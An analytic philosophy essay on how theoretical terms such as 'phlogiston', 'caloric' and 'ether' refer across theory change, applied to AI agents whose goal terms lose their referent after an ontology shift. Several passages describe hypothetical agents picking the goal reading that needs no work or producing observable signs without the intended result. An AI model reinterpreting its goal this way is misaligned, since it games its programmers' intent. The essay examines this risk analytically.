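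Kitcher had anticipated some of these difficulties. In 1978 he accepted that historians would be unable to decide some cases, but thought it enough if they could list the possible referents, since they could then compare each version of an old claim with a modern theory. In 1982 he described two attitudes a scientist might have toward a description. A scientist might hope that it fits a natural kind, a class of things that really belong together, and be willing to give up the description if it did not. Or the scientist might intend to refer to whatever fits the description, natural kind or not. This clarifies what historians should look for, but it relies on what the scientist would have done in other circumstances, so McLeish's last objection applies to it.

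Brigandt's other main criticism is that describing conceptual change as a change in reference leaves out much of what matters. Classical geneticists used the concept of a gene to predict patterns of inheritance and to explain differences, such as why one fly has orange eyes and another does not, but they could not explain how an eye gets its color. The molecular concept helped biologists explain how cells make particular substances, and Brigandt thinks this was the main progress, rather than any new way of picking out genes. Kitcher had said in 1982 that his account was incomplete and that molecular genetics also deepened the explanations of classical genetics. In 1993 he treated conceptual and explanatory progress separately, but Brigandt objects that better concepts are often what make better explanations possible. The criticism seems right about genetics, but it matters less for an agent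 ordered to obtain a certain gas, because the agent first needs to know which gas to obtain.

Even a reliable way of sorting the uses might not settle the philosophical dispute. In *The Flight to Reference*, Bishop and Stich (1998) argue that philosophers cannot draw conclusions about truth or existence from a theory of reference without first showing that the theory satisfies basic principles, such as the principle that "pig" refers to something if and only if it is a pig. They think Kitcher's defense of realism omits this step. *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism* (2011) grants that some terms of the phlogiston theory referred but denies that realism should depend on this.

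### Two orders that used to be one

Suppose two agents use the phlogiston theory as their world model. One has orders to fill a room with dephlogisticated air, and the other to remove all phlogiston from it. Taken literally, the second order is alarming even before any ontology shift, because Stahl held that wood, metals and all parts of animals contain phlogiston. But if that order covers only the air, a believer in phlogiston would expect both orders to have the same result.

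The agents then adopt Lavoisier's chemistry. If the first agent's goal term goes back to Priestley's samples, it should replace the air with oxygen. A 30-cubic-meter room holds about 40 kilograms of oxygen at normal pressure. Making that much by Priestley's method would take about 540 kilograms of red calx and leave half a ton of mercury. If the term goes back to Stahl's definition, the result depends on the wording. The agent cannot supply a gas produced by removing phlogiston from air, because there is no phlogiston to remove. But if the order is for air that contains no phlogiston, the air already in the room meets it.

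On Stahl's definition, the second agent also has nothing to do. But if its programmers wrote the order after deciding, as Priestley did, that phlogiston was inflammable air, the agent should remove hydrogen. Ordinary air contains about half a part per million of hydrogen gas, or roughly 15 milliliters in this room. The qua problem is dangerous here because the samples of inflammable air were samples of both a gas and a chemical element. An agent that tried to remove all of the element would have to remove the water vapor and anyone in the room, since hydrogen makes up about a tenth of a person's weight.

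The two orders were equivalent only because the phlogiston theory connected them. An agent that rebinds each term separately, using the best explanation of how its programmers came to use that term, may fill one room with oxygen and leave the other almost unchanged.

### A symbol stored once and consulted many times

Kitcher's account applies to people who produce a new token each time they speak. An agent's goal might contain a single token, produced when the programmers wrote the goal. Then there is only one initiating event to find, and we need to explain why the programmers gave the agent that goal. The term refers to oxygen if they wrote the goal after watching mice thrive in the new gas, but it may refer to nothing if they copied the goal from a textbook that defined the term in Stahl's way.

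Alternatively, the agent might produce a new token each time it consults its goal. Kitcher allows a token to get its referent from the same speaker's earlier usage, so an agent that only looks up its goal would keep the original referent. But he also thought that scientists frequently renew and extend the connections between their words and the world, and a learning agent would probably do the same. Suppose that the first agent tests gases with a candle and finds a cylinder of nitrous oxide, in which candles also burn brightly. It labels the cylinder "dephlogisticated air" and later reasons from its measurements of the contents. By Kitcher's rule, some of its later uses of the symbol refer to nitrous oxide. If these uses guide its actions, it will fill the room with a gas that cannot keep anyone alive, and this will achieve its goal, given what the goal term referred to on those occasions.

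A scientific community can benefit from this flexibility because other people can notice the mistake and stop using the word that way. For a goal, it would be safer to count only the events behind the programmers' original use. New samples would then be evidence about the term's referent but could not change it.

The agent would be better placed than a historian to sort its own uses of a term by referent, because it could log the observations and assumptions behind each use, whereas historians have only Priestley's writings. But while it believed the phlogiston theory, it would have no reason to record whether a conclusion about dephlogisticated air depended on the definition or on the samples, since it would treat them as interchangeable. The log would have to be detailed enough for the agent to answer a question that arises only after the ontology shift. For a claim like Priestley's about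 the air left over from the calx, even a complete log would show that the agent had relied on both.

The agent could also restart a copy of itself with the old model, tell it that phlogiston does not exist and ask what it had meant. McLeish's objection would still apply, because the copy's answer might be a new decision rather than a report of what the symbol had referred to. Programmers could avoid relying on that answer by deciding in advance, as Kitcher's two scientists do, whether the agent should go by the samples or the description if the samples turn out not to fit the description. Without such an instruction, an agent that interprets its own goal has an incentive to choose Stahl's definition, since the room may need no work under it.

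## "Caloric" and the mixed theories of reference, 1976 to 2026

The phlogiston theory and many others worked well for a time, although their central terms seem to have referred to nothing. Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, used a list of such theories to argue that a theory's success is poor evidence that its terms refer. Several philosophers have defended mixed theories of reference, which require both a causal link to the referent and a description that the referent fits. "Caloric", the old name for a supposed fluid of heat, is a hard case for these theories because energy and entropy each do part of what physicists once thought caloric did, but neither is a fluid.

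### Laudan's list

Realists such as Putnam had argued that science succeeds because its terms refer, so its success is a reason to believe that they do. Laudan counted a theory as successful if it explained a broad range of things and made correct predictions. He listed twelve theories that had been successful but whose central terms, by present standards, referred to nothing. Three concerned living things (the four humors, vital forces and spontaneous generation), and one was a geology that assumed a universal flood. The others were the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, circular inertia, electric effluvia, phlogiston, caloric, a vibratory theory of heat, and the optical and electromagnetic ethers.

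Laudan's best example is probably the optical ether. Augustin Fresnel's theory of light as waves in an ether implied that the shadow of a round disc would have a bright spot at its center, and experimenters found the spot. Laudan also gave examples of theories that failed for a long time even though their central terms did refer. Most eighteenth-century chemists gave up on atoms, and geologists rejected Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift for about thirty years.

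A realist could retreat to the claim that only some of a successful theory's terms refer. Laudan replied that realists would then have no reason to require, as Putnam had recommended, that new theories keep the referents of old ones. An agent has the same difficulty with its goal, because the goal term may refer to nothing even if the agent's world model has predicted everything correctly so far.

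### What caloric explained, and what replaced it

Cummiskey (1992), in *Reference Failure and Scientific Realism*, describes caloric as a subtle fluid that was supposed to be impossible to create or destroy and to sit in other substances like water in a sponge. Lavoisier thought it got between the molecules of a body and pushed them apart, which explained why things expand when heated. Scientists also used it to explain melting, boiling, conduction, radiation and the role of heat in chemical reactions. Laudan names Count Rumford among those who used the theory, although Rumford is better known for attacking it.

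The theory was also useful for measurement. In the 1780s Lavoisier and Pierre-Simon Laplace measured the heat a body gave off by weighing the ice it melted, which makes sense if heat is a fluid that passes from the body into the ice without loss. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot analyzed steam engines on the same assumption. He thought caloric does work as it falls from a hot boiler to a cold condenser, like water turning a mill wheel, and that all of it reaches the condenser.

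Friction was harder to explain. In 1798 Rumford reported that boring a cannon produced heat for as long as the horses kept turning the machinery, but a fluid stored in the metal should have run out. In the 1840s James Joule stirred water with paddles driven by falling weights and found that a given amount of work always produced the same amount of heat. If work can turn into heat, heat is not conserved. The new theory treated heat as a form of energy, which is conserved, so it explained the old experiments on heat transfer equally well. Carnot's main conclusions about engines also survived, but the quantity that passes undiminished through an ideal engine turned out to be what Rudolf Clausius named entropy in 1865.

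### Letting reference follow the causal role

Clyde Hardin and Alexander Rosenberg answered Laudan in *In Defense of Convergent Realism* (1982). They argued, among other things, that realists may let a term refer to whatever plays the causal role the old theory gave its referent. Physicists now use the electromagnetic field to explain much of what they once explained by the ether, so "ether" could have referred to the field all along.

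Laudan (1984), in *Realism without the Real*, objected that this makes reference far too easy. Aristotle explained the fall of heavy bodies by their natural place, Descartes by vortices and Newton by gravitational attraction. If playing the same role is enough for reference, Aristotle and Descartes were referring to gravitational attraction without knowing it, even though their theories had no room for a force acting at a distance. All three were addressing the same problem, but Laudan denied that this meant they were talking about the same thing. He also thought that the reply gave up what realists most wanted. If a theory can succeed and its terms can refer even though it is badly wrong about what exists, the success of present theories is no reason to believe what they imply about the world's basic contents.

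An agent's builders also have reason to worry about a rule that is too tolerant, though they care less about defending realism. Under such a rule, an agent would almost never report that its target does not exist, because something nearly always plays a similar role. The rule also assumes that one thing takes over the whole role, which is roughly true of the ether but not of caloric.

### Adding a description to the cause

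The mixed theories keep the causal link but limit what can count as the cause. Berent Enç made an early argument for this in 1976. Hao adapts one of Enç's examples, in which a gardener named Smith finds his lettuces destroyed and decides to call whatever did it Snowwhite. The next morning he finds a broken teacup. He has no basis for saying whether Snowwhite broke it unless he has inferred something about what destroyed the lettuces, perhaps from teeth marks or footprints. Enç thought that a name for something nobody can point at has to come with some supposed properties and a mechanism by which the thing produces its effects.

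Nola (1980), in *Fixing the Reference of Theoretical Terms*, likewise argued that scientists' theoretical beliefs must help fix what a term refers to. They cannot introduce it simply as a name for whatever causes certain observations. On Nola's version, which Hao quotes, scientists who introduce a term T believe that all T have a causal power P, which in circumstances C produces the observations O. "Phlogiston" can then fail to refer, because nothing has the power that chemists attributed to phlogiston. Oddly, if T exists, "T has the power P" is true by definition, so nobody could later discover that T exists but lacks P.

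Cummiskey wanted a looser description, because scientists who introduce a term usually don't know the essential properties of the thing they are looking for. He borrowed the philosopher Richard Boyd's idea that some metaphors help to constitute a theory. Physicists supposed that the ether was like a liquid but not actually a liquid, and left it to later research to find out where the likeness held. On Cummiskey's account, people are justified in believing that such a term refers if it meets four conditions:

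1. Scientists have causal contact with something through their instruments.
2. A metaphor indicates what kind of thing it is.
3. The resulting research accounts for the observations.
4. Further research fills in the metaphor, so that scientists learn more and more about the thing's nature.

Caloric met the first three conditions but not the fourth. Physicists who studied it learned a great deal about melting and heat transfer but very little about the fluid itself. Cummiskey adds that when this happens, scientists should doubt that the thing exists, even while the theory is at its most useful. An agent could apply this advice before any ontology shift by checking whether it has learned anything new from its model about the referent of its goal term. But it isn't clear from a metaphor which similarities matter. Energy, like a fluid, moves from place to place and keeps the same total, so a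 generous judge might say that the caloric metaphor succeeded.

### Psillos on phlogiston, ether and caloric

Stathis Psillos tried to say which parts of the description matter. His account, causal descriptivism, appeared in a book in 1999 and in revised form in *Causal descriptivism and the reference of theoretical terms* (2012). Rivat reconstructs it as three conditions. A term t in a theory T refers to x if:

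1. scientists introduced or used t to pick out the cause x of some observed phenomena;
2. x fits the core causal description, which consists of what would have to be true of anything that played this causal role;
3. the core description captures the properties of x that T cannot do without in explaining the phenomena.

Beliefs outside the core can be false without affecting reference. To apply the test, we need to separate the core from everything else that scientists believed:

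| Term | Core causal description | What fits it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phlogiston | A substance that causes burning and leaves the burning body | Nothing | Refers to nothing |
| Ether | A structure that carries light waves and stores their energy | The electromagnetic field | Refers to the field |
| Caloric | A conserved fluid that flows from hot bodies to cold ones and pushes molecules apart | Nothing | Refers to nothing |

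Psillos needed "ether" to refer because he accepted that the ether had been essential to the success of nineteenth-century optics. He therefore left the belief that it was a mechanical substance out of the core. Caloric is less of a threat to a realist, because the measurements of Lavoisier and Laplace work whether or not heat is a fluid. But someone who applied Psillos's treatment of the ether to caloric could also drop "fluid" from its core. The core would then describe something conserved that flows from hot bodies to cold ones, and energy fits that description in experiments where no work is done.

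Rivat has a related worry that, without its mechanical nature and molecular structure, the ether is described so thinly that the description might also fit a collection of photons. In his 2012 version, Psillos argued that scientists generally take care to give enough description to pick out one thing, but not so much that a change of theory would leave the term without a referent. Hao doubts that this care is enough, because physicists firmly believed that electrons had a definite position and momentum at all times.

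### The core as James Clerk Maxwell saw it

Stanford (2003), in *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism*, objects that Psillos could choose the core of "ether" only because he knew what came later. Scientists who worked with the ether had a different view of its core. In his 1873 treatise on electricity and magnetism, Maxwell insisted that a material medium must hold energy after it leaves one body and before it reaches another. He thought only a material substance could do the ether's job.

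Stanford gives two more examples. Lavoisier found it hard to conceive of the phenomena of heat without a real, material fluid. In 1892 the biologist August Weismann argued that the hereditary material must divide differently among the cells of a growing body, since cells with identical material could not differ as much as they do. In fact, most cells in a body carry the same genes. All three men were leading experts on their own theories but were wrong about which properties the causal role required. Stanford concludes that present scientists cannot trust their judgments of this kind either.

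Psillos could still be right about what "ether" referred to, since the word might have referred to the field in 1873 even if nobody alive could have known it. Stanford's point is about what people can know while they still hold a theory, which is also what matters to builders who want to write the core of a goal term into an agent in advance. If Maxwell had given a machine the goal of measuring the ether, he would probably have listed "material" among the ether's essential properties, and the machine would have had to stop once physicists abandoned the mechanical ether.

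Unlike Maxwell, an agent that has just changed models has the new theory, so it can check which of the old descriptions still fit something. But it can also use the new theory to pick whichever core descriptions give the answer it wants. Stanford detects "more than a whiff of ad hoc-ery" in Psillos's method, which Psillos used to defend a philosophical position. An agent could have a stronger motive to choose conveniently, because its goal might be much easier to satisfy under one choice of core than another.

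### Asking where the old theory was accurate

In 2025, Rivat tried to do without hindsight by adding to Psillos's conditions the requirement that x be specifiable within the range over which the theory makes accurate predictions. For example, when Ernest Rutherford fired positively charged particles at metal foil, some of them bounced back. Their energies showed that the positive charge in each atom was concentrated in something very small and heavy, but not what it was like inside. On Rivat's account, Rutherford's "atomic nucleus" referred to that compact charge. Describing it as a single point did not help fix the reference, because the experiments did not reach such small distances.

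In some cases scientists can estimate the range before they have a better theory. Rivat begins with Galileo's law that falling bodies accelerate at a constant rate g, and adds every correction that might depend on the height z above the ground:

acceleration = g·(1 + a₁·z/z₀ + a₂·(z/z₀)² + …).

Here z₀ is the unknown height at which the law breaks down, and a₁, a₂ and so on are unknown numbers. Suppose somebody who has never heard of Newton measures the acceleration 10 kilometers up and finds it 0.31 percent smaller than on the ground. If a₁ is about 1 in size, the usual first guess, z₀ is about 3,200 kilometers. In Newton's theory z₀ is the Earth's radius, 6,371 kilometers, and a₁ is −2, so the guess is off by only a factor of two. At heights far below z₀, the corrections are tiny whatever causes them. Rivat argues that descriptions which hold in that range will probably survive a change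 of theory, and so will the reference of terms that depend only on those descriptions.

Rivat disagrees with Psillos about the ether. Experiments had shown that light behaves like a wave over fairly large distances, so physicists could refer to light waves. But nobody in Maxwell's time could test claims about the ether's molecular structure, which concerned much smaller distances. "Ether" therefore failed to refer, and physicists at the time had no good reason to think it referred. Eighteenth-century chemists had good evidence that burning involves an exchange of some substance, and they could have referred to it by a term that left open whether the burning body released or absorbed it. "Phlogiston" failed to refer because it implied that the body released the substance, which went beyond their evidence.

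This partly answers Stanford, since Maxwell could have reached the same verdict on the ether without knowing the later theory. An agent could also use the test before an ontology shift to check whether its goal term depends on claims about conditions it has never explored. It could then warn its programmers while they were still available.

Someone still has to supply the core description for the test, and Rivat treats that choice as an input. If the core of "ether" includes a molecular structure, the term fails, but if the core is only a wavelike pattern that carries energy, it may pass. So the disagreement between Psillos and Maxwell comes up again before the test begins. The range in which a theory is accurate can also be hard to recognize. Galileo's law becomes inaccurate as height increases, and height was already a quantity in the theory. The caloric theory is accurate when no work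 turns into heat or heat into work, but its supporters thought such conversions never happen, so they had no reason to treat them as a limit. Rivat mentions "caloric" as an example of a term that failed to refer, but doesn't go through the case.

### Building the experiment into the description

Hao's 2026 account replaces the estimate of a theory's range with a record of what the experimenters did. The description that fixes a term's reference gives the causal properties by which scientists detected the thing, along with the experimental set-up and surroundings in which it appeared to have those properties. Physicists in the early 1900s wrongly thought that electrons always have a definite position and momentum. But the tracks in a cloud chamber, where charged particles leave visible trails of droplets, are far too coarse to reveal the difference. Hao therefore counts the description as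 exactly true of electrons in a cloud chamber, and anyone who builds a chamber from the original instructions will still detect them.

Hao's main objection to Rivat concerns Priestley's "dephlogisticated air". Priestley's theory of the gas was completely wrong, so it was not accurate in any range. Yet Hao agrees with Kitcher that Priestley referred to oxygen when he described his experiments. Priestley's instructions for making the gas still work, and the gas still affects breathing and burning as he reported.

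The set-up fixes the reference without becoming part of the term's meaning. "Electron" refers to electrons everywhere, even if the first cloud chambers were all in the northern hemisphere. Later speakers can also use the word without knowing how it got its referent, which avoids Nola's odd consequence. This account also explains how one word can have two referents. Wolfgang Pauli used "neutron" in 1930 for an undetected light particle, now called the neutrino, and James Chadwick used it in 1932 for the heavy particle he had just found. An agent told in 1932 to count neutrons would have needed to know whether the speaker meant Pauli's particle or Chadwick's.

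When scientists introduce a term before they have detected anything, as with "quark" in 1964, Hao falls back on descriptivism. Until experiments supply a causal link, the term applies only to something that fits the theoretical description exactly. One error in the description would therefore leave a goal about something still undetected without a target.

On Hao's account, "phlogiston" fails to refer for much the same reason as on Psillos's. Experimenters can record the set-up without hindsight, because they know how they built their apparatus. Choosing the causal properties without hindsight is harder. For "dephlogisticated air", Hao lists that the gas comes from the red calx of mercury and is good for breathing and burning, but not Priestley's claim that it was good for burning because it could absorb a lot of phlogiston. A modern reader would understandably leave that claim out, but Priestley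 might not have.

Caloric, which Hao does not discuss, shows how much depends on this choice. In an ice calorimeter like the one Lavoisier and Laplace used, something leaves the hot body, is conserved, and melts ice in proportion to its amount. If electrons count as having definite positions in a cloud chamber, energy could equally count as a conserved stuff that flows through the calorimeter, and "caloric" would then have referred to energy all along. To avoid this result, Hao would have to insist that being a fluid is one of the properties by which scientists detected caloric, but the amount of melted ice indicates only how much heat has arrived, not what heat is made of.

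### Keeping the caloric in a tank constant

Suppose that an agent uses the caloric theory as its world model and has to keep the amount of caloric in a rigid tank constant. A partition divides the tank in half, with one mole of helium at 300 kelvins on one side and a vacuum on the other. The agent insulates the tank. According to its model, caloric can then neither enter nor leave the tank, and none can be created or destroyed inside it, so the agent needs to do nothing more.

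The agent then adopts modern thermodynamics, in which there is no caloric. If it looks for whatever plays caloric's role, it finds two candidates. The table compares them in five processes, in all of which a believer in caloric would expect the amount to stay the same:

| Process | Internal energy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Mix 1 kg of water at 80°C with 1 kg at 20°C in an insulated vessel | unchanged | rises by about 36 J/K |
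| Run an ideal engine between 600 K and 300 K | 1,200 J leaves the hot body, 600 J reaches the cold one | 2 J/K leaves the hot body, 2 J/K reaches the cold one |
| Let one mole of gas expand into a vacuum to twice its volume | unchanged | rises by about 5.8 J/K |
| Slowly compress one mole of helium at 300 K to half its volume in an insulated cylinder | rises by about 2,200 J | unchanged |
| Stir one mole of helium at 300 K in an insulated tank, using 100 J of work | rises by 100 J | rises by about 0.33 J/K |

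Internal energy behaves like caloric when water mixes, and entropy does in Carnot's engine. Neither behaves like caloric when the agent stirs the gas, and this kind of evidence defeated the caloric theory.

Now the partition breaks and the gas fills the whole tank. The gas does no work, because nothing resists its expansion, and no heat gets through the insulation, so its internal energy stays the same. Its temperature also stays the same, because the energy of an ideal gas depends only on temperature. Its entropy rises by R·ln 2, or about 5.8 J/K, where R is the gas constant, 8.314 joules per kelvin for each mole.

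If "caloric" refers to internal energy, the agent can leave the tank alone. If it refers to entropy, the agent has to remove the extra 5.8 J/K. Cooling the gas to about 189 kelvins would do this, but it would also remove more than a third of the gas's internal energy. With a piston, the agent could satisfy both readings by pushing the gas back into its original half of the tank while holding it at 300 kelvins. This would take at least 1,700 joules of work, all of which would have to leave the tank as heat.

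The accounts of reference disagree about whether the agent should do any of this. On Psillos's account, with "fluid" in the core, the goal term refers to nothing, and Rivat's remark about caloric implies the same, so the agent should report that the order has no target. On Hao's account, the answer may depend on which apparatus the programmers learned the word from. If it was a calorimeter, there is a good case that the word refers to energy, but if it was an ideal steam engine, entropy fits better. Most people who used the word would have learned about both and thought they were measuring the same fluid.

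As with electrons and mass, the programmers' purpose would be a better guide. If they wanted the tank to stay warm, nothing has gone wrong. If they were saving the gas to drive an engine, they lost up to 1,700 joules of work when the partition broke, and they could not detect that loss by measuring the internal energy. While they believed in caloric, they had no reason to say which they wanted, because they would have expected good insulation to be enough for both.

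## Continuity without sameness of reference, 1989 to 2011

Each account so far is meant to establish what an old term referred to, but for "caloric" the evidence supports more than one answer. In 1989 the philosopher John Worrall proposed looking for continuity in the equations and relations that carry over from one theory to the next. If he is right, an agent might sometimes be able to carry out an old order without deciding what its goal term refers to. Michael Bishop and Stephen Stich later questioned whether a theory of reference can settle what exists, and Hasok Chang argued that scientists partly choose which of their terms survive.

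### Equations that outlive their objects

Worrall's main example was Fresnel's theory of light. Fresnel worked out how much light a sheet of glass reflects by treating light as a vibration of ether particles. If the light vibrates at right angles to the plane containing the incoming and reflected rays, the size of the reflected vibration, as a fraction of the incoming one, is

sin(i − r) / sin(i + r),

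where i and r are the angles that the ray makes with the perpendicular to the surface, outside and inside the glass. For ordinary glass and an incoming angle of 45 degrees, r is about 28 degrees and the fraction is about 0.30. The energy depends on the square of this, so the glass reflects about 9 percent of the light. Maxwell's theory gives the same formula, but the vibrating quantity is the strength of an electric field instead of the velocity of ether particles. Worrall concluded that Fresnel was wrong about the nature of light but right about its structure. This view is called structural realism.

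Physicists rarely carry over an equation this exactly. More often they recover the old equation as a limit of the new one, as with Newton's laws at low speeds. Stemeroff (2022) also cites Psillos's worry that keeping structure may be only a practical habit. Physicists have good reason to reuse mathematics that works, whether or not it describes anything hidden.

James Ladyman extended the idea to chemistry. According to his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Structural Realism*, burning, breathing and the calcination of metals are one kind of process in both the phlogiston theory and Lavoisier's theory, and the smelting of ore is the reverse. This was a real discovery, since burning and breathing have little obvious resemblance. In *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism*, Ladyman argues that the phlogiston theory was to some extent right about the world's causal structure.

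Scientists may keep a term after changing almost everything they believe about its referent. They still speak of atoms, for example, though the ancient atom was indivisible and the modern one has parts. In Ladyman's view, the ether has more in common with the electromagnetic field than ancient atoms have with modern ones. The survival of a term is therefore a poor measure of how much the old theory got right, so Ladyman does not rest the case for realism on whether the old terms referred.

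### Schurz's correspondence theorem

Laudan had objected that successive theories show no systematic correspondence above the level of observation. Schurz, in *Preservation of Empirical Success and Intertheoretical Correspondence*, replies with a theorem about when they must. Let T be the old theory, T* the new one, and φ an expression of T such as "is rich in phlogiston". The theorem has four conditions:

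1. T and T* share a vocabulary for describing observations. They also share a range of circumstances, A, which divides into at least two kinds, A₁ to Aₙ. For metals, these might include heating in air and immersion in acid.
2. According to T, φ has an observable sign Rᵢ in each kind of circumstance: if x is in circumstances Aᵢ, then φ(x) if and only if Rᵢ. Someone who has seen how a metal behaves in air can therefore predict how it will behave in acid.
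3. T* yields the same predictions, and needs its own theoretical terms to do so.
4. In neither theory does a theoretical description of a thing imply anything about what experimenters will do with it.

If these conditions hold, T* contains an expression φ* such that, in all the circumstances in A,

φ(x) if and only if φ*(x).

The proof relies on the fact that nobody can learn what acid does to a metal just by watching metals heated in air. T* has to connect the two through descriptions of the metal's hidden state, one for metals that react and another for metals that do not. Schurz uses the fourth condition to show that each description is the negation of the other, so a single property plays the role that φ played. The proof holds even if T and T* contradict each other, because it uses only the part of T in the second condition, which is consistent with T*.

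The second condition is the most demanding. Aristotle's physics had a separate cause for each kind of motion, so none of its causes connected two kinds of circumstance. Schurz therefore finds no counterparts for them in Newton's physics.

The phlogiston theory dealt successfully with the burning of organic material, the calcination of metals, the formation of salts from metals and acids, and the reversal of the last two processes. The word "phlogiston" has no counterpart in modern chemistry, because the observations did not identify phlogiston by itself. But being rich in phlogiston corresponds to being electropositive, that is, tending to give up electrons. Losing phlogiston corresponds to donating electrons to the atoms of another substance when a chemical bond forms. Schurz and Votsis (2014) add in *Reconstructing Scientific Theory Change by Means of Frames* that taking up phlogiston corresponds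 to accepting electrons when such a bond breaks.

Mercury complicates the match because it forms a calx when heated in air but does not dissolve in hydrochloric acid. If phlogiston-richness were a yes-or-no property, the old theory would make a false prediction about mercury, modern chemistry would not reproduce that prediction, and the third condition would fail. Schurz's conditions also cover measurable quantities, so a defender could treat phlogiston-richness as a matter of degree and say that dissolving in acid requires more of it than forming a calx does.

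Bringing in electrons also faces a historical objection. Hricko (2016), in *How and How Not to Be Whiggish About 'Phlogiston'*, argues that it distorts the past to say that "phlogiston" sometimes referred to free electrons, but not to say that it sometimes referred to hydrogen. On Hricko's account, terms refer through the operations scientists use to identify things. Priestley could collect hydrogen in a vessel, but he had no way of identifying an electron. Schurz's claim is more modest, since it concerns the loss of phlogiston, not phlogiston itself, and Schurz calls the reference "indirect".

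### Orders that do not need a referent for "phlogiston"

Suppose that an agent whose world model is the phlogiston theory has orders to keep an iron fence from losing its phlogiston. It then adopts modern chemistry. By Schurz's correspondence, it should keep the iron from donating electrons to oxygen, which it can do by painting the fence or coating it with zinc. It does not have to decide what phlogiston was. The same method works for some other orders but not for all:

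| Order in terms of phlogiston | Counterpart in modern chemistry |
|---|---|
| Keep the fence from losing phlogiston | Keep the iron from donating electrons to oxygen |
| Return the phlogiston to this calx | Turn the oxide back into metal |
| Choose the metal that is richest in phlogiston | Choose the most electropositive metal |
| Collect a kilogram of phlogiston | None |

Schurz distinguishes between an expression's outer structure, which is how its referent is connected with observable events, and its inner structure, which is what the old theory said the referent consists of. The phlogiston theory was right about the outer structure of losing phlogiston but wrong about the inner structure, because no special substance leaves the metal. The first three orders depend only on outer structure, but the last is about the substance itself, and the theorem does not help with it.

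Before any ontology shift, programmers could use this distinction by asking whether they want a certain effect or a certain substance. If they only want the fence to stay sound, they can write the order to specify the fence's observable condition without mentioning phlogiston. But de Blanc's thermometer illustrates the risk of relying too heavily on observable conditions, since an agent could produce the observable signs without the thing they normally indicate.

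### When several things share a structure

Schurz's theorem applies only within A, and even there a term may have more than one counterpart. For example, "donates electrons" and "forms a bond with an electronegative element" apply to the same metals in all the reactions that the phlogiston theory explained. But if someone gives an iron ball a positive electric charge, the ball loses electrons without forming a compound, so only the first description applies. An agent ordered to keep the ball from losing phlogiston would have failed if "losing phlogiston" means donating electrons, but succeeded if it means forming such a bond.

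The theorem implies that rival counterparts agree inside A, but they may differ outside it. Schurz (2009), in *Structural Correspondence, Indirect Reference, and Partial Truth*, also applies the theorem to "mass", which has rest mass and relativistic mass as counterparts. The theorem as stated requires exact agreement, and the two masses agree exactly only for a body at rest, so the fit is loose. Schurz considers combining rival counterparts into one expression of the form "this or that", but admits that this formal trick leaves the ambiguity in place, and it would not help an agent that had to choose between them.

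Schurz's counterpart for the amount of caloric in a substance is the average kinetic energy of its molecules. This seems to be the wrong quantity, because two kilograms of water should contain twice as much caloric as one kilogram at the same temperature, but the average energy per molecule is the same in both. The average is closer to temperature than to an amount of heat. An agent ordered to double the caloric in a bucket of water could add another bucketful at the same temperature if it took caloric to be an amount of heat, or make the water much hotter if it used Schurz's average.

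Structure alone would leave even more possibilities open. A weight on a spring and the charge in a simple electric circuit can obey the same equation, so an agent that knew its goal term only through that equation could not tell which one to control. The mathematician Max Newman made a more general objection in 1928, in reply to Bertrand Russell's claim that science reveals only the structure of the world. Suppose all we know about four hidden objects is that some relation puts them in order from first to fourth. This is true of any four objects, because any ordering of them counts as a relation in the mathematical sense, so we have learned only how many objects there are.

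In 1985 William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman applied Newman's objection to the Ramsey sentence, in which variables replace a theory's new terms. If a theory is consistent, everything it implies about observations is true, and the world contains enough objects, then its Ramsey sentence is also true. On this reading, two theories that predict the same observations would be equally true. In *On the Unity and Continuity of Science*, Nespica argues that a version of the objection also affects Worrall's claim about successive theories.

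Some structural realists reply that only natural relations should count, much as Lewis replied to Putnam. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Demopoulos objected that theories can also make significant claims about relations that are not natural. Others keep the ordinary meaning of words such as "extended", which apply to both visible and hidden things. Schurz's theorem is less exposed to Newman's objection, because φ* must be an expression of the new theory that yields the right predictions. But the expression can be long and artificial, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it picks out a kind of thing anybody would want.

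### From a theory of reference to a claim about existence

Bishop and Stich had a different reason for not relying on reference. They describe a common form of argument in which a philosopher adopts a theory of reference, uses it to show that a term refers or fails to refer, and then draws a conclusion about what exists or which statements are true.

Some philosophers hold that everyday psychology is a badly mistaken theory, and that a term refers only to things with most of the properties its theory describes. They infer that "belief" refers to nothing, so beliefs do not exist. William Lycan allows that everyday psychology may be badly wrong but prefers the causal theory of reference. On his view, "belief" probably refers to some inner state that carries information, even if that state has few of the properties people expect, so beliefs do exist.

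Both arguments depend on the principle that something is a belief if and only if "belief" refers to it. Bishop and Stich agree that any reference relation must satisfy this trivial-sounding principle, but neither side has shown that the relation it proposes between words and things does so. The two relations pick out different things, so at most one of them satisfies the principle, and perhaps neither does.

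Kitcher suggested a reply based on the discovery of Neptune. Astronomers inferred that the planet existed and then drew further conclusions about it. Similarly, a historian might infer what Priestley was referring to and then conclude that some of his statements were true. Bishop and Stich answer that the astronomers had a well-confirmed theory to support each step, whereas Kitcher has no such theory connecting truth with the relation he calls reference. They say they would accept any sound argument for that connection.

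Kitcher's defenders could test the relation on words whose application is not in doubt. If it connects "pig" with all pigs and nothing else, and does equally well with thousands of other words, that would be some evidence that it satisfies the principle. But the rival theories would probably pass most of these tests too. They differ on words such as "phlogiston", where nobody can independently check the answer.

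Deflationary theories of reference avoid the problem because they include almost no account of what reference is. On these theories, the meaning of "refers" consists of facts like the fact that "pig" refers to pigs. The principle then needs no defense, but the second stage of the argument no longer works, because we would have to know whether beliefs exist before we could say whether "belief" refers to anything. A deflationary theory would be just as unhelpful to an agent that had given up the phlogiston theory, since it would imply that "dephlogisticated air" refers to dephlogisticated air, if there is any.

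### Whether a goal needs the missing step

An agent could go through the same three stages with a goal. Suppose it is ordered to give people what they desire, and it adopts a theory of the brain that does not mention desires. If it uses the descriptive theory of reference, it may conclude that the order is empty. If it uses Lycan's, it will look for a brain state that "desire" refers to and try to satisfy that. In either case it needs a principle connecting reference with success, such as that the order is fulfilled when people get the objects of whatever states "desire" refers to.

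Programmers, unlike philosophers, can choose a relation between symbols and things and build an agent whose goal counts as achieved when whatever stands in that relation to the goal term has the required property. The principle then holds by design. One agent might interpret "dephlogisticated air" using a stored description and another using stored samples. They would act differently, but neither would be mistaken about the goal its programmers gave it.

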